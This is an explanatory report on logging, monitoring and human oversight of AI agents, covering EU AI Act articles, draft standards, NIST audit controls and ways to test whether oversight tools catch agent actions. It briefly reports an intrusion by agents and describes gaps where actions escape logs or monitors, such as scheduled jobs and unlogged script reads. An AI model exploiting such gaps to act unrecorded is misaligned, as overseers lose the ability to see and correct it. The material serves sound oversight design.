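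OpenAI claims that its present monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged. If the monitor falsely flagged 1 percent of 20,000 agents, staff would have to resolve 200 false alerts, each within half an hour, and might come to treat alerts as they treated the one in June.

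OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately, even when its information is incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), it will also provide regular updates, monitor training more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. An Australian official's email, quoted by Information Age, mentions press reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer limit would have made the Medicare breach public by 28 August, nearly two weeks before the agency received its email. The deadline would have been later if the count began only after OpenAI had established the facts, which it gave as its reason for the delay.

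## What do laws and technical standards require?

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on logs and human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, lists the areas in which a system's purpose can make it high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunding 54 euros for a cracked kettle falls into none of these categories.

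That could change if the company also let its agents decide which customers may pay for a new oven in instalments, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess whether people are creditworthy. Splitting the work among three agents wouldn't avoid this classification, because the draft guidelines treat agents that coordinate linked actions as one system if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. Having an employee confirm each decision wouldn't avoid it either. Some cases will remain doubtful. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI.

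Legislators have also postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a system already in service by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether replacing the model inside an agent would count.

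### What must a log contain under Article 12?

The record-keeping rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, or to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The provider develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it professionally. A company that builds agents for its own use is both provider and deployer.

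Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For an agent that lets customers pay in instalments, the provider has to work out which events are relevant to log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a list of tool calls, inputs and outputs is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The 640-euro oven refund supports this view, since its tool calls looked normal and the missing evidence concerned a person's approval. But this is an interpretation of the law, and Article 12 does not mention approvals outside biometrics. It also does not mention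 protection against alteration, so a log in a table that staff can edit could satisfy its wording.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the refund company stored only new text, at 0.32 GB a day, it would accumulate about 58 GB in six months. That period would have covered the 97 days of the Medicare case, but not the full year for which Microsoft's Copilot logs may have lacked file names. The requirement applies only to logs under the company's control, and a model provider or another firm's agent may hold part of the trace.

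### What must a supervisor be able to do under Article 14?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and guard against over-relying on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit for noticing a problem or stopping an action.

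Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such controls suit agents. An emergency shutdown needs triggers that someone can specify in advance, and an agent that has done something irreversible may have no safe state to return to. The refund company's payments go out after two seconds, so the second objection clearly applies once the agent has paid. It is weaker if the harness holds each payment until a check finishes, because stopping the agent during the hold prevents the payment.

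They also find a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to take, but in their reading the deployer has no clear duty to carry them out. The deployer must still follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it when serious risks appear, and assign competent people with the necessary authority.

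This reading may understate the deployer's duties. Article 26 refers to the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for implementing the oversight measures that the provider indicates, which seems to imply that it will implement them. If the instructions said that an employee must approve every instalment plan above 1,000 euros, a company that skipped this approval could hardly claim to have followed them. Vague instructions such as "ensure suitable supervision" would give the company much more discretion.

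### Does Article 14 require evidence for each action?

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that oversight of an agent has to produce evidence for each action. For example, an agent may have permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless alone, but together they can amount to stealing data and then destroying the evidence. Approving the model before deployment would not reveal this. The post therefore proposes that a tool check every consequential action, either allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person, and store the reason in a hash-chained log. The tool should also record how uncertain its risk estimate is, because a risk of 0.4 with a range of 0.35 to 0.45 calls for a different response from the same risk with a range of 0.15 to 0.85.

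In the comments, Remy Wehrung replies that it is more basic to ask why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He argues that responsibility begins with the people who set those permissions and decided when the agent must ask for help. He worries that a company could use runtime checks as a substitute for justifying those decisions, or rely on an oversight tool that nobody outside the company can inspect. He also objects that this kind of oversight is disproportionate, since regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes.

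Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, answers that banks do score every transaction and send only a small fraction to people. Without a record of what the agent did, he argues, the company can offer only its own statement that its design was careful. The two end up fairly close, since Wehrung accepts measurable oversight at runtime and traceable evidence afterwards, and Sirkkavaara accepts that whoever grants the permissions must justify them.

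Neither man's view is official guidance, and the post promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that produces this kind of evidence. The post also describes Article 14 as an obligation on deployers, although the article's design duties fall on providers.

The wording of the Act supports Wehrung on the narrow legal question. Article 14 requires that people can override an output, but it doesn't generally require a recorded decision about every output. The Act has an explicit rule for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally verify each match before anyone acts on it, and Article 12 requires the log to identify them. It would be odd to include this rule for biometrics if the general rule already required evidence for each action.

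Sirkkavaara's practical argument is stronger. Without a record of the 640-euro refund and of any request for approval, an investigator can't find out whether a person could have stopped the refund. But the post's example also shows that judging each call separately isn't enough, because all three calls might pass. Someone has to compare the calls with each other, or follow Wehrung and withhold one of the permissions.

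### How far have the European standards got?

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into detailed ones. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

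European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In October 2025 the bodies allowed delayed AI standards to skip the usual formal vote if they had passed a round of comments and voting. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

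| Document | Subject | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | Adopted in July, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, circulated for comment from May |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, German comment period ended on 7 October |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events in AI systems | European version still a final draft |

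Only the first of these gives a presumption of conformity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That standard covers how a provider organises its work. A vendor's claim that its log conforms to the harmonised standard for Article 12 is therefore premature.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, while the European logging standard relates it to the Act. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the international draft covers common logging capabilities and an information model, and addresses monitoring, auditability, security and privacy. The entry lists June 2027 as the European publication date.

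The logging draft published in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on reassessing which events to log, storage and retention, and protecting the log. According to VDE, a German technical association, it also distinguishes changes inside the system from changes around it. For the refund company, a fall in the agents' accuracy would be an internal change, and a sudden increase in claims that mention lawyers would be an external one. A log of both would help an investigator explain why wrong refunds had increased.

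The draft on human oversight comes closer to the problems supervisors have. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) separates retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also includes clauses on the time available to react, cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time, overload, and testing whether people accept the machine's output too readily. If these clauses stay in the final version, a provider would find it harder to argue that a stop button is enough oversight for a payment that takes two seconds. The clauses may still set few limits. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the planned standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but no threshold for sufficient accuracy.

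### What happens when the log breaks?

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), an older catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this question directly, which the AI Act's rules on logs don't. Federal agencies select controls from it for their systems, and other organisations may adopt it voluntarily. Its fifth revision, from 2020, wasn't written for AI agents, but most of its audit controls fit them well.

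| Control | What it requires | In the oven case |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3, content of records | Type of event, time, place, source, outcome, and the identities involved | A successful refund at 10:05, the agent that requested it, and the customer's account |
| AU-5, logging failures | An alert to named people within a set time, and further actions chosen beforehand | Page the supervisor within five minutes and hold all payments |
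| AU-9, protection of records | Protection of logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | Staff who handle refunds can't edit the entries |
| AU-12, generation of records | Records of the selected types of event from the selected parts of the system | Entries from the harness and the payment gateway |

AU-5 leaves the time limit and the further actions blank for the organisation to fill in. NIST's examples of actions include overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and ceasing to generate records. Overwriting keeps the agents working but destroys old evidence, ceasing to generate records lets them keep working unrecorded, and shutting down stops every refund. An organisation can satisfy the basic control with either a fail-open or a fail-closed design, but it has to make that choice itself rather than leave it to the software.

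A stricter, optional addition to AU-5 limits that freedom. When specified kinds of logging failure occur, the system must shut down fully or partly, or continue with limited functions, unless another way to log is available. The refund company could comply by continuing order searches but pausing payments. Another addition requires a warning when log storage reaches a chosen percentage of capacity, so that staff can act before logging fails.

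The control depends on someone or something detecting the failure. Jing's ledger and OpenAI's customer audit logs both lost entries without triggering an alert. A rule to alert staff within five minutes would not have helped in either case until someone could detect the missing entries.

AU-12 has a similar limit. It covers only the event types and parts of the system that the organisation has selected, so a scheduled job on a forgotten server can go unrecorded. SP 800-53 also has a stricter control, AC-25, based on Anderson's reference monitor. None of NIST's standard sets of controls includes AC-25, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

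NIST has begun to adapt the catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it proposed guidance for applying the controls, with separate versions for single agents and for several agents working together. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers for information about securing agents.

### What does OpenTelemetry standardise?

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for traces, so that a company can read records from different vendors with one tool. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for the main events in an agent's work, including creating an agent, invoking it, calling a model and executing a tool. A record can include the agent's name, the tool's name, the call's ID, the number of tokens used and the type of any error. The shared names make it much easier to match a framework's records with a gateway's.

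The conventions recommend leaving out the text of instructions, messages and model outputs unless the user chooses to record it. A tool call's arguments and results are optional too. With the default settings, the seventeenth call in the kettle case could appear as a successful two-second use of the payment tool, with no mention of the 54 euros. Leaving out this content protects customers' privacy and saves storage, and the remaining record is enough to find a slow tool. An accountant would need more detail, so support for OpenTelemetry doesn't show that a product's records are auditable.

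In late 2025 the project still gave these conventions the status "Development", so names and structures could change. A company that keeps traces for years should record which version of the conventions each trace uses. Otherwise, a later search for refunds may miss entries written under an older name.

### Which of the four requirements does each text state?

The table covers only what each text states directly. A company might infer further requirements from a general duty, for example that it needs complete logs because it has a duty to monitor risks.

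| Text | Visibility | Auditability | Completeness | Low overhead | Number given | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events that support monitoring | Traceability | Only events relevant to its three purposes | No | None | Usually the provider |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | No | No | No | Two reviewers, for biometric matches only | Usually the provider |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Monitoring by the deployer | Retention of logs | No | No | Six months | National authorities |
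| Draft EN 18229-1 and 18229-3 | Monitoring and reaction time | Storage and protection of logs | Reassessment of events to log | No separate clause | Not final | Usually the provider |
| SP 800-53, audit controls | Alerts when logging fails | Content and protection of records | Selected events and components | No | Blanks for the organisation to fill | The organisation's own or independent assessors |
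| OpenTelemetry | Events for a display | Only partly by default | No | Message content off by default | None | No designated body |

None of these texts specifies what share of actions a log must capture or how much delay a check may add. The only figure in the table that would apply to an ordinary high-risk agent is the six-month retention period, which a company could meet with an incomplete log.

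As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the AI Act doesn't require a regulator to approve a system before it goes on the market. Providers mostly assess their own systems, and the Act requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities usually enforce the high-risk rules. The Commission's AI Office enforces them instead if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

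The authorities rely partly on providers to report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to the AI system. Establishing that link is difficult with agents because harm may result from a combination of the model, its tools and its settings, and several companies may hold the evidence. If the instalment agent wrongly refused hundreds of customers and the log did not connect the refusals to the model's responses, the provider could not show whether it had anything to report.

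## How can the requirements be written so that a tool can fail them?

These laws and standards set no figures for coverage or delay, so a company that buys or builds an oversight tool has to write its own. A testable requirement includes a quantity, a threshold, the operating conditions and a test. "Full visibility" has none of these, so no demonstration could prove the vendor wrong. "95 percent of tool calls appear within 5 seconds at 80,000 calls a day" includes the first three. For the test, the company can run a program that makes calls with unique codes and records when each code reaches the supervisor's display.

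A poor tool could still pass this version. It allows 5 percent of the 80,000 daily calls, or 4,000, to appear late or never. The agents pay only about 3,200 refunds a day, so the tool could delay every payment and still meet the threshold. The daily total averages 2.8 calls a second over eight hours, and the requirement doesn't cover bursts of 20 calls in one second. A stricter version would be: "At 20 calls a second, 95 percent of payments and 95 percent of other calls appear within 5 seconds, and all of them within 60."

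*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends defining what to measure as a behaviour rather than a product feature, establishing what happened from a source other than the tool, and reporting the exact configuration. Testers should measure how much of the behaviour reaches the log before they measure how much of it the tool detects. Otherwise, if a monitor catches 60 percent of wrong refunds, nobody can tell whether it missed the other 40 percent because its rules are weak or because it never received them.

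### Seven measures of a record

The appendix of *Auditable Agents* turns its five dimensions of auditability into metrics. Seven of them decide whether a record is good enough.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Action coverage | relevant actions in the record / all relevant actions |
| Record fidelity | average, over the recorded actions, of (needed fields in the record / all needed fields) |
| Phase coverage | phases visible in the record / phases that took place |
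| Gap burden | total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Policy decidability | policies that the record can decide / all policies |
| Attribution completeness | relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility / all relevant actions |
| Integrity strength | level 0 (none), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed) |

An action counts as recorded if at least one field about it survives. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same kind. The chain of responsibility runs from the component that carried out the action back to the person or organisation that initiated it.

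Suppose the 640-euro oven refund consists of ten relevant actions, and an auditor needs four fields for each. For the payment, the fields are the amount, the card, the time and the result.

| Action | Phase | Needed fields in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | Checking | 4 of 4 |
| 2. Read the delivery record | Checking | 4 of 4 |
| 3. Read the refund policy | Checking | 4 of 4 |
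| 4. Start the voucher script | Calculating | 3 of 4, output missing |
| 5. Script opens the price list | Calculating | None |
| 6. Manager approves 640 euros | Approval | None |
| 7. Pay 640 euros | Payment | 3 of 4, card missing |
| 8. Email the customer | Closing | 2 of 4, text and result missing |
| 9. Correct the stock count | Closing | 4 of 4 |
| 10. Close the case | Closing | 4 of 4 |

Eight of the ten actions left some trace, and four of the five phases are visible, so

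action coverage = 8 / 10 = 0.80

record fidelity = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 0.875

phase coverage = 4 / 5 = 0.80.

The gap burden is one step, or 25 minutes if the manager took that long to answer, so the company has to choose a unit and keep to it. The fidelity is 0.875 even though the missing fields include the card, which the auditor needs most. An average over all fields can hide this, so the company should list the fields that every payment must have.

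By convention, action coverage is 1 if no relevant actions took place, so a vendor can get a perfect score by demonstrating the tool on an idle agent. A requirement should therefore state a minimum number of relevant actions.

Nobody knows the total number of relevant actions in normal operation, so *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) divides the number of observed and validated mandatory events by the number expected under an independently written rule. If every refund above 200 euros must produce an approval, a payment and a closing entry, then 50 such refunds should produce 150 events. A record with 147 of them has 98 percent coverage. This figure can be calculated every evening, but it reflects only the events named in the rule.

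### Thresholds and the Auditability Card

*Auditable Agents* combines the seven thresholds into a vector, which is simply an ordered list:

θ = (coverage, fidelity, phases, gap burden, decidability, attribution, integrity)

An agent's run is auditable only if its gap burden is at or below its threshold and every other metric is at or above its own. The thresholds in the table below are invented.

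| Metric | Oven refund | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 0.80 | 0.95 | Fail |
| Record fidelity | 0.875 | 0.85 | Pass |
| Phase coverage | 0.80 | 1 | Fail |
| Gap burden | 1 step | 0 steps | Fail |
| Policy decidability | 0.50 | 1 | Fail |
| Attribution completeness | 0.70 | 0.90 | Fail |
| Integrity strength | 2 | 2 | Pass |

Decidability is 0.50 because the record is enough to check only two of the company's four policies. It shows that the refund didn't exceed the price and that the email followed the payment, but not whether a manager approved the refund or whether the money went to the right card. Attribution is 0.70 because the two unrecorded actions have no chain and the payment's chain stops at the agent.

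The metrics show that recording the manager's approval would be the most helpful repair. It would raise action coverage to 0.90, phase coverage to 1, decidability to 0.75 and attribution to 0.90, and reduce the gap burden to zero. The run would still fail because of the price list and the card.

*Auditable Agents* acknowledges that it offers no empirical guidance on choosing thresholds. Its definition also applies to a single run, so a company with 4,000 cases a day has to decide what share of them must pass. One way to choose a threshold is to convert it into a number of daily failures. Coverage of 99.9 percent would leave about three of the 3,200 daily refunds unrecorded, which is hard to defend when all three can be found in the payment provider's log.

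The same paper proposes an Auditability Card, six questions that developers should answer about any agent system. The paper gives partial answers for Aegis, the gateway by Yuan and colleagues. The last column adds a test for each answer.

| Question | Answer for Aegis | Test at the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and decision | Perform known actions by every known route |
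| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Have one agent pass a case to another |
| Which policies can a program check? | Configurable rules, with the decision stored beside each call | Ask for a verdict on the 200-euro rule in 50 cases |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate executor and session, and part of the delegation chain | Trace a payment back to the manager who approved it |
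| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | Change one entry and cut off the last ten |
| What happens when logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | Remove an hour of the log and try to rebuild it |

A tool can't fail the card, because a vendor can complete it with honest but poor answers, such as "no built-in recovery". The card can still help identify which claims to test.

### What 3,000 seeded actions can prove

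A seeded action is one that the tester performs deliberately to see whether the tool records it. Suppose the tool misses a share m of all actions. The chance that it records all of n seeded actions is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves reasonably possible, with 95 percent confidence:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 seeded actions with none missed, m is about 0.1 percent. At 80,000 calls a day, that still allows 80 unrecorded actions.

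| Seeded actions, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Unrecorded calls a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 80 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 |
| 240,000 | 0.00125% | 1 |

The true number may be zero, but to show that it is at most one a day, the company would need to seed as many actions as its agents make calls in three days. If the tool misses one of 3,000 seeded actions, the upper limit rises to about 0.16 percent, or 126 calls a day. The company should decide before the test whether one miss means failure, because afterward it will be tempted to explain the miss away.

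The calculation assumes that the seeded actions are independent and resemble real ones. Three thousand order searches that all pass through the same line of code are closer to one test than to 3,000. Seeding 200 actions on each of the 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues listed would be better, but even if the tool misses none of them, that shows only that the miss rate on any one path is below about 1.5 percent.

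Seeded actions also test only the routes the tester thought of. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions. A tester who hadn't thought of the scheduler wouldn't have seeded a refund from a scheduled job, and the tool could have received a perfect score.

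Tests derived from the tool itself are weaker still. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes a program that writes detection rules for security logs. The researchers tested each rule on a log line built from the rule's own first keyword. They acknowledge that a 100 percent success rate on such lines shows that the software runs, not that the rules would catch new attacks. At the refund company, someone other than the tool's developers should choose the seeded actions, and the list should also include every route that an incident or a reconciliation reveals.

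### Breaking the system on purpose

A tool that records everything during normal operation may lose entries when a component fails. In a fault-injection test, the tester deliberately causes failures, for example by restarting the gateway, filling the disk or cutting the connection just after a payment request. The tester then compares the tool's record with what the receiving service did.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, ran such tests on a small agent system that added alerts, updated tickets and changed the state of cases. The tests covered ten kinds of fault, with 7,513 trials on each of two computers, one running Windows and the other Linux. A separate database recorded what actually happened at the receiving end. The table compares three of the designs. "Durable" means the system saves its actions so they survive a crash.

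| | Fail-open, not durable | Fail-closed, not durable | Fail-closed, durable, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions carried out | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Actions repeated after a crash or replay | 117 of 200 | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Operations a second, Linux | 319 | 319 | 42 |
| Operations a second, Windows | 20.6 | 21.5 | 3.0 |

Refusing unauthorised actions did not measurably reduce speed. Durably storing authorisations and an ordinary log roughly halved it, and the complete design ran at about one-seventh of the fail-open speed. On the Windows computer, the complete design ran barely faster than the refund company's average of 2.8 calls a second, so calls would queue during a busy quarter of an hour. But the test on that computer ran at low priority and wrote to an external USB drive, so a speed requirement has to name the hardware.

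The trials also show that a system can prevent double payments without knowing whether a payment happened. Xu switched off only the step that queries the receiving service about its actions before a crash. No action was repeated, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the system couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. A refund agent with this problem wouldn't pay anyone twice, but it couldn't tell a customer whether her money was on its way. The company therefore needs separate requirements for duplicate payments and for the time it takes to settle an interrupted payment.

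When Xu prevented the evidence from being written properly, the complete design left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The design sends an action before storing the evidence, and does not mark the action as complete if the evidence is missing. A refund could therefore be paid while the record still listed it as unfinished. The disk test should check that no new payment starts when the disk is full, and what happens to a payment already under way.

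A tester must also confirm that each fault really occurred. Xu had to classify 500 trials per computer as unknown because there was no proof that a reply had been lost or delayed, and then ran more trials with receipts for each fault. In the tests by Jing, one injected fault silently stopped working after a change to the software. As a result, the share of faults in which the system safely refused to act seemed to fall from 87.5 to 81.2 percent, although the system had not become less safe, and the same mistake could as easily make a tool look better.

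Xu's results come from one author's system and have not been peer-reviewed. All the trials reuse 24 constructed cases, and Xu warns against treating them as hundreds of independent cases. The results are more useful for choosing tests than for predicting how often another product would fail.

### Load tests at a stated log size

A load test should report p95 and p99 latency at a stated number of calls per second and a stated number of entries in the log. With 1,000 calls, only ten are slower than the p99 value, so a few unusually slow calls can shift it a lot. With a full day's 80,000 calls, 800 are slower, so a few have much less effect.

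Jing ran one system for 24 hours and found that its delay rose by 50 milliseconds for every 10,000 entries in its ledger. For the refund company, that would add 400 milliseconds every day. After a repair, the rise was 25.1 milliseconds. Jing then noticed that the test program was reading the whole ledger to find a single recent entry. With this corrected, the rise in a six-hour run was only 4.6 milliseconds, so much of the original problem came from the test. But even at that rate, the delay would grow by 1.1 seconds after a month, if the trend continued to 2.4 million entries. The company should therefore fill the log before the test starts.

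Each kind of event needs its own overhead figure. Shah and Kathrotia timed 20,000 entries in their own recording software. Most kinds took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, but recording a context compaction took 81.6 because the software compares the text before and after. A test that uses only short cases might never trigger a compaction, so it would miss the slowest operation.

A storage limit in megabytes also means little unless it states what it includes. Shah and Kathrotia store mainly identifiers and digests in each record and keep the full text elsewhere. Their records average 524 bytes, which would come to 42 MB for 80,000 calls. Xu's complete design added about 10 KB per action, or 816 MB a day.

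### Can an outsider reconstruct a case?

The most direct way to test auditability is to give an outsider only the record of a case and ask for a verdict. The company can stage some of the cases so that it knows the right answers.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system with permanent logs and presents a 56-second episode, with six model calls and five tool calls, as fully reconstructable from those logs without access to the running system. But the episode was selected for the paper. A requirement should specify a random sample of episodes, because developers naturally pick cases they understand and can fill gaps in the logs from memory.

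*AGATE* (2026), a paper on a defence against attacks on agents, uses a more systematic measure. For 53 of its 63 test scenarios, the researchers listed the stages that should appear in the evidence. They found 334 of the 376 stages (89 percent) on one platform and 328 (87 percent) on the other. They report these figures separately from the share of attacks detected, because a system can stop an attack but record it poorly. Some stages were missing because the system had refused an action before reaching them, so a missing stage isn't always a logging fault.

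A reconstruction may fail because of the auditor rather than the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), on AI agents for scientific research, separates the two causes by giving the same automated auditor different traces. The refund company could do something similar by giving comparable auditors the same cases in two record formats. If an auditor answers "The record does not settle this", that should count as a failure of the record. A confident wrong answer is worse, because it could lead the company to blame the wrong employee, and should be counted separately.

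A small sample also makes the result imprecise. If an outsider is right about 45 of 50 cases, the share they would get right across all cases could be between about 78 and 97 percent.

### Planted errors for supervisors

The company also has to test the people who use the tool. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If a monitor flags 80 percent of wrong refunds and the reviewers reject 70 percent of those, they catch 56 percent together, and the rest are paid. The paper also proposes measuring the whole delay:

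time to repair = action to flag + flag to review + review to repair

Measuring the monitor's delay separately from the wait for a reviewer shows where to spend money. A faster monitor saves little time if flags wait two hours for a reviewer. A sudden increase in flags lengthens that wait, so the test should run on a day with the usual number of flags.

A catch rate means little unless the requirement also states how hard the errors are to spot and how much effort reviewers may spend. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had falsified some of the ratings. The experts recognised 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those four points off. A test that plants large errors, such as a 6,400-euro refund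 for a 640-euro oven, will therefore overstate how often reviewers catch smaller ones.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with one wrong figure. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48 percent with three lookups and all of them with nine. Each result rests on only 25 faulty drafts, but it is plausible that people also catch more errors when they can check more. A refund company's requirement should therefore fix the time per case at the two minutes its reviewers actually have.

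The test set needs correct cases too, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used 20 sets of financial documents without errors and 100 with exactly one planted error each. A separate program confirmed that every planted error was present. The monitored results for the faulty sets were statistically indistinguishable from those for the clean ones. The researchers could show this only because they knew where the errors were.

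About 80 planted refunds are enough to estimate a catch rate near 70 percent to within ten percentage points. The company should spread them over several weeks, since reviewers who see 80 wrong refunds in one morning will start looking for them. It should also score whether reviewers decide correctly, not how fast or satisfied they are, because the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people faster and more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate.

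### Mandato's published targets

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) sets out an evaluation plan for a gateway that compares each tool call with a digitally signed authorisation. The system is still being built, so the figures are targets rather than results. Racioppi describes the measurements as "chosen so that failure is possible and informative", and two of the targets meet that standard.

For calls that need no human approval, the target is a p95 overhead of at most 5 percent of the tool's median running time. Racioppi plans to measure it with 10, 100 and 1,000 permissions, under artificial load and on replayed real traces. The target would allow 100 milliseconds of delay for a payment that takes two seconds, but only half a millisecond for a database search that takes 10 milliseconds. Aegis, with a p95 of 14.7 milliseconds, would pass only if the median tool took at least 294 milliseconds. The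 same gateway could pass at one company and fail at another because their agents use different tools. A limit in milliseconds for each kind of call would be easier to interpret.

The completeness target is a log entry for every call that reaches the receiving servers, even when the gateway restarts or its decision service goes down. Racioppi treats even one missing entry as a defect. Taking the total from the receiving servers is a good choice because it includes calls the gateway fails to log. However, a script's read of a local file never reaches those servers, so neither count would include it. The plan also doesn't cover a full disk.

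Racioppi also plans to measure how long an independent person needs to verify a million records on ordinary hardware. The refund company would produce a million records in 12.5 days. The plan sets no time limit, so the gateway can't fail this part as written. Adding "within ten minutes" would make it a requirement.

The targets for delay and completeness may be difficult to meet together. On Windows, the p95 delay of Xu's complete design was 1.32 seconds longer than that of the fail-open design. Under Mandato's rule, the extra delay would be acceptable only for tools that take more than 26 seconds. A faster disk would reduce the difference, but waiting for safe storage before continuing will always add some delay.

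### A specification for the refund agents

The specification below assumes 200 agents, 80,000 calls in eight hours, bursts of 20 calls a second for ten minutes, and a ledger that already holds 2.4 million entries. The specification lists the version of every component, and the company repeats the tests each month and after every update. The thresholds are examples, and another company would choose different ones.

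| Requirement | Threshold | Test | What the company relaxed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 95% of payments and 95% of other calls within 5 seconds, all within 60 | Coded calls during a burst | Freshness, from 1 second, so that the display shows only entries already safe on disk |
| Delay on ordinary calls | p95 of 20 ms, p99 of 50 ms | One day's load on the full ledger | Depth of checking: fixed rules run first, and a model checks a sample later |
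| Delay on payments | p95 of 6 seconds | The same load test | Speed, so that a model can compare the claim with the order and the ledger can save the entry |
| Record of payments | 100%, with every mismatch explained within one working day | Daily comparison with the provider's log | Nothing |
| Record of other calls | No misses | 3,000 seeded actions, 200 on each of 15 routes | Certainty: up to 80 missed calls a day could escape the test, but a limit of one would need 240,000 seeded actions |
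| Files opened by scripts | All files in the customer and price folders | Seeded reads during a burst | Completeness elsewhere, so that the event buffer doesn't overflow |
| Failures | No payment starts without a working gateway and ledger, and every interrupted payment is settled within 10 minutes of recovery | 100 trials each of a restart, a full disk and a lost reply | Availability: an outage of half an hour delays about 250 cases |
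| Reconstruction | An outsider is right about at least 45 of 50 cases | Random cases from the last 90 days, 30 minutes each | Auditability of older cases, because the company deletes customers' letters after 90 days |
| Protection of the record | An outside auditor receives the latest digest every hour | Change an entry, cut off the end, rebuild the chain | Protection of the last hour, about 10,000 entries on average and more after a burst, to avoid sending a digest after every call |
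| Alerts | At most 320 a day, with at least 80% of planted wrong refunds flagged | 80 planted refunds over 20 working days | Detection, from 95%, so that two reviewers can keep up |
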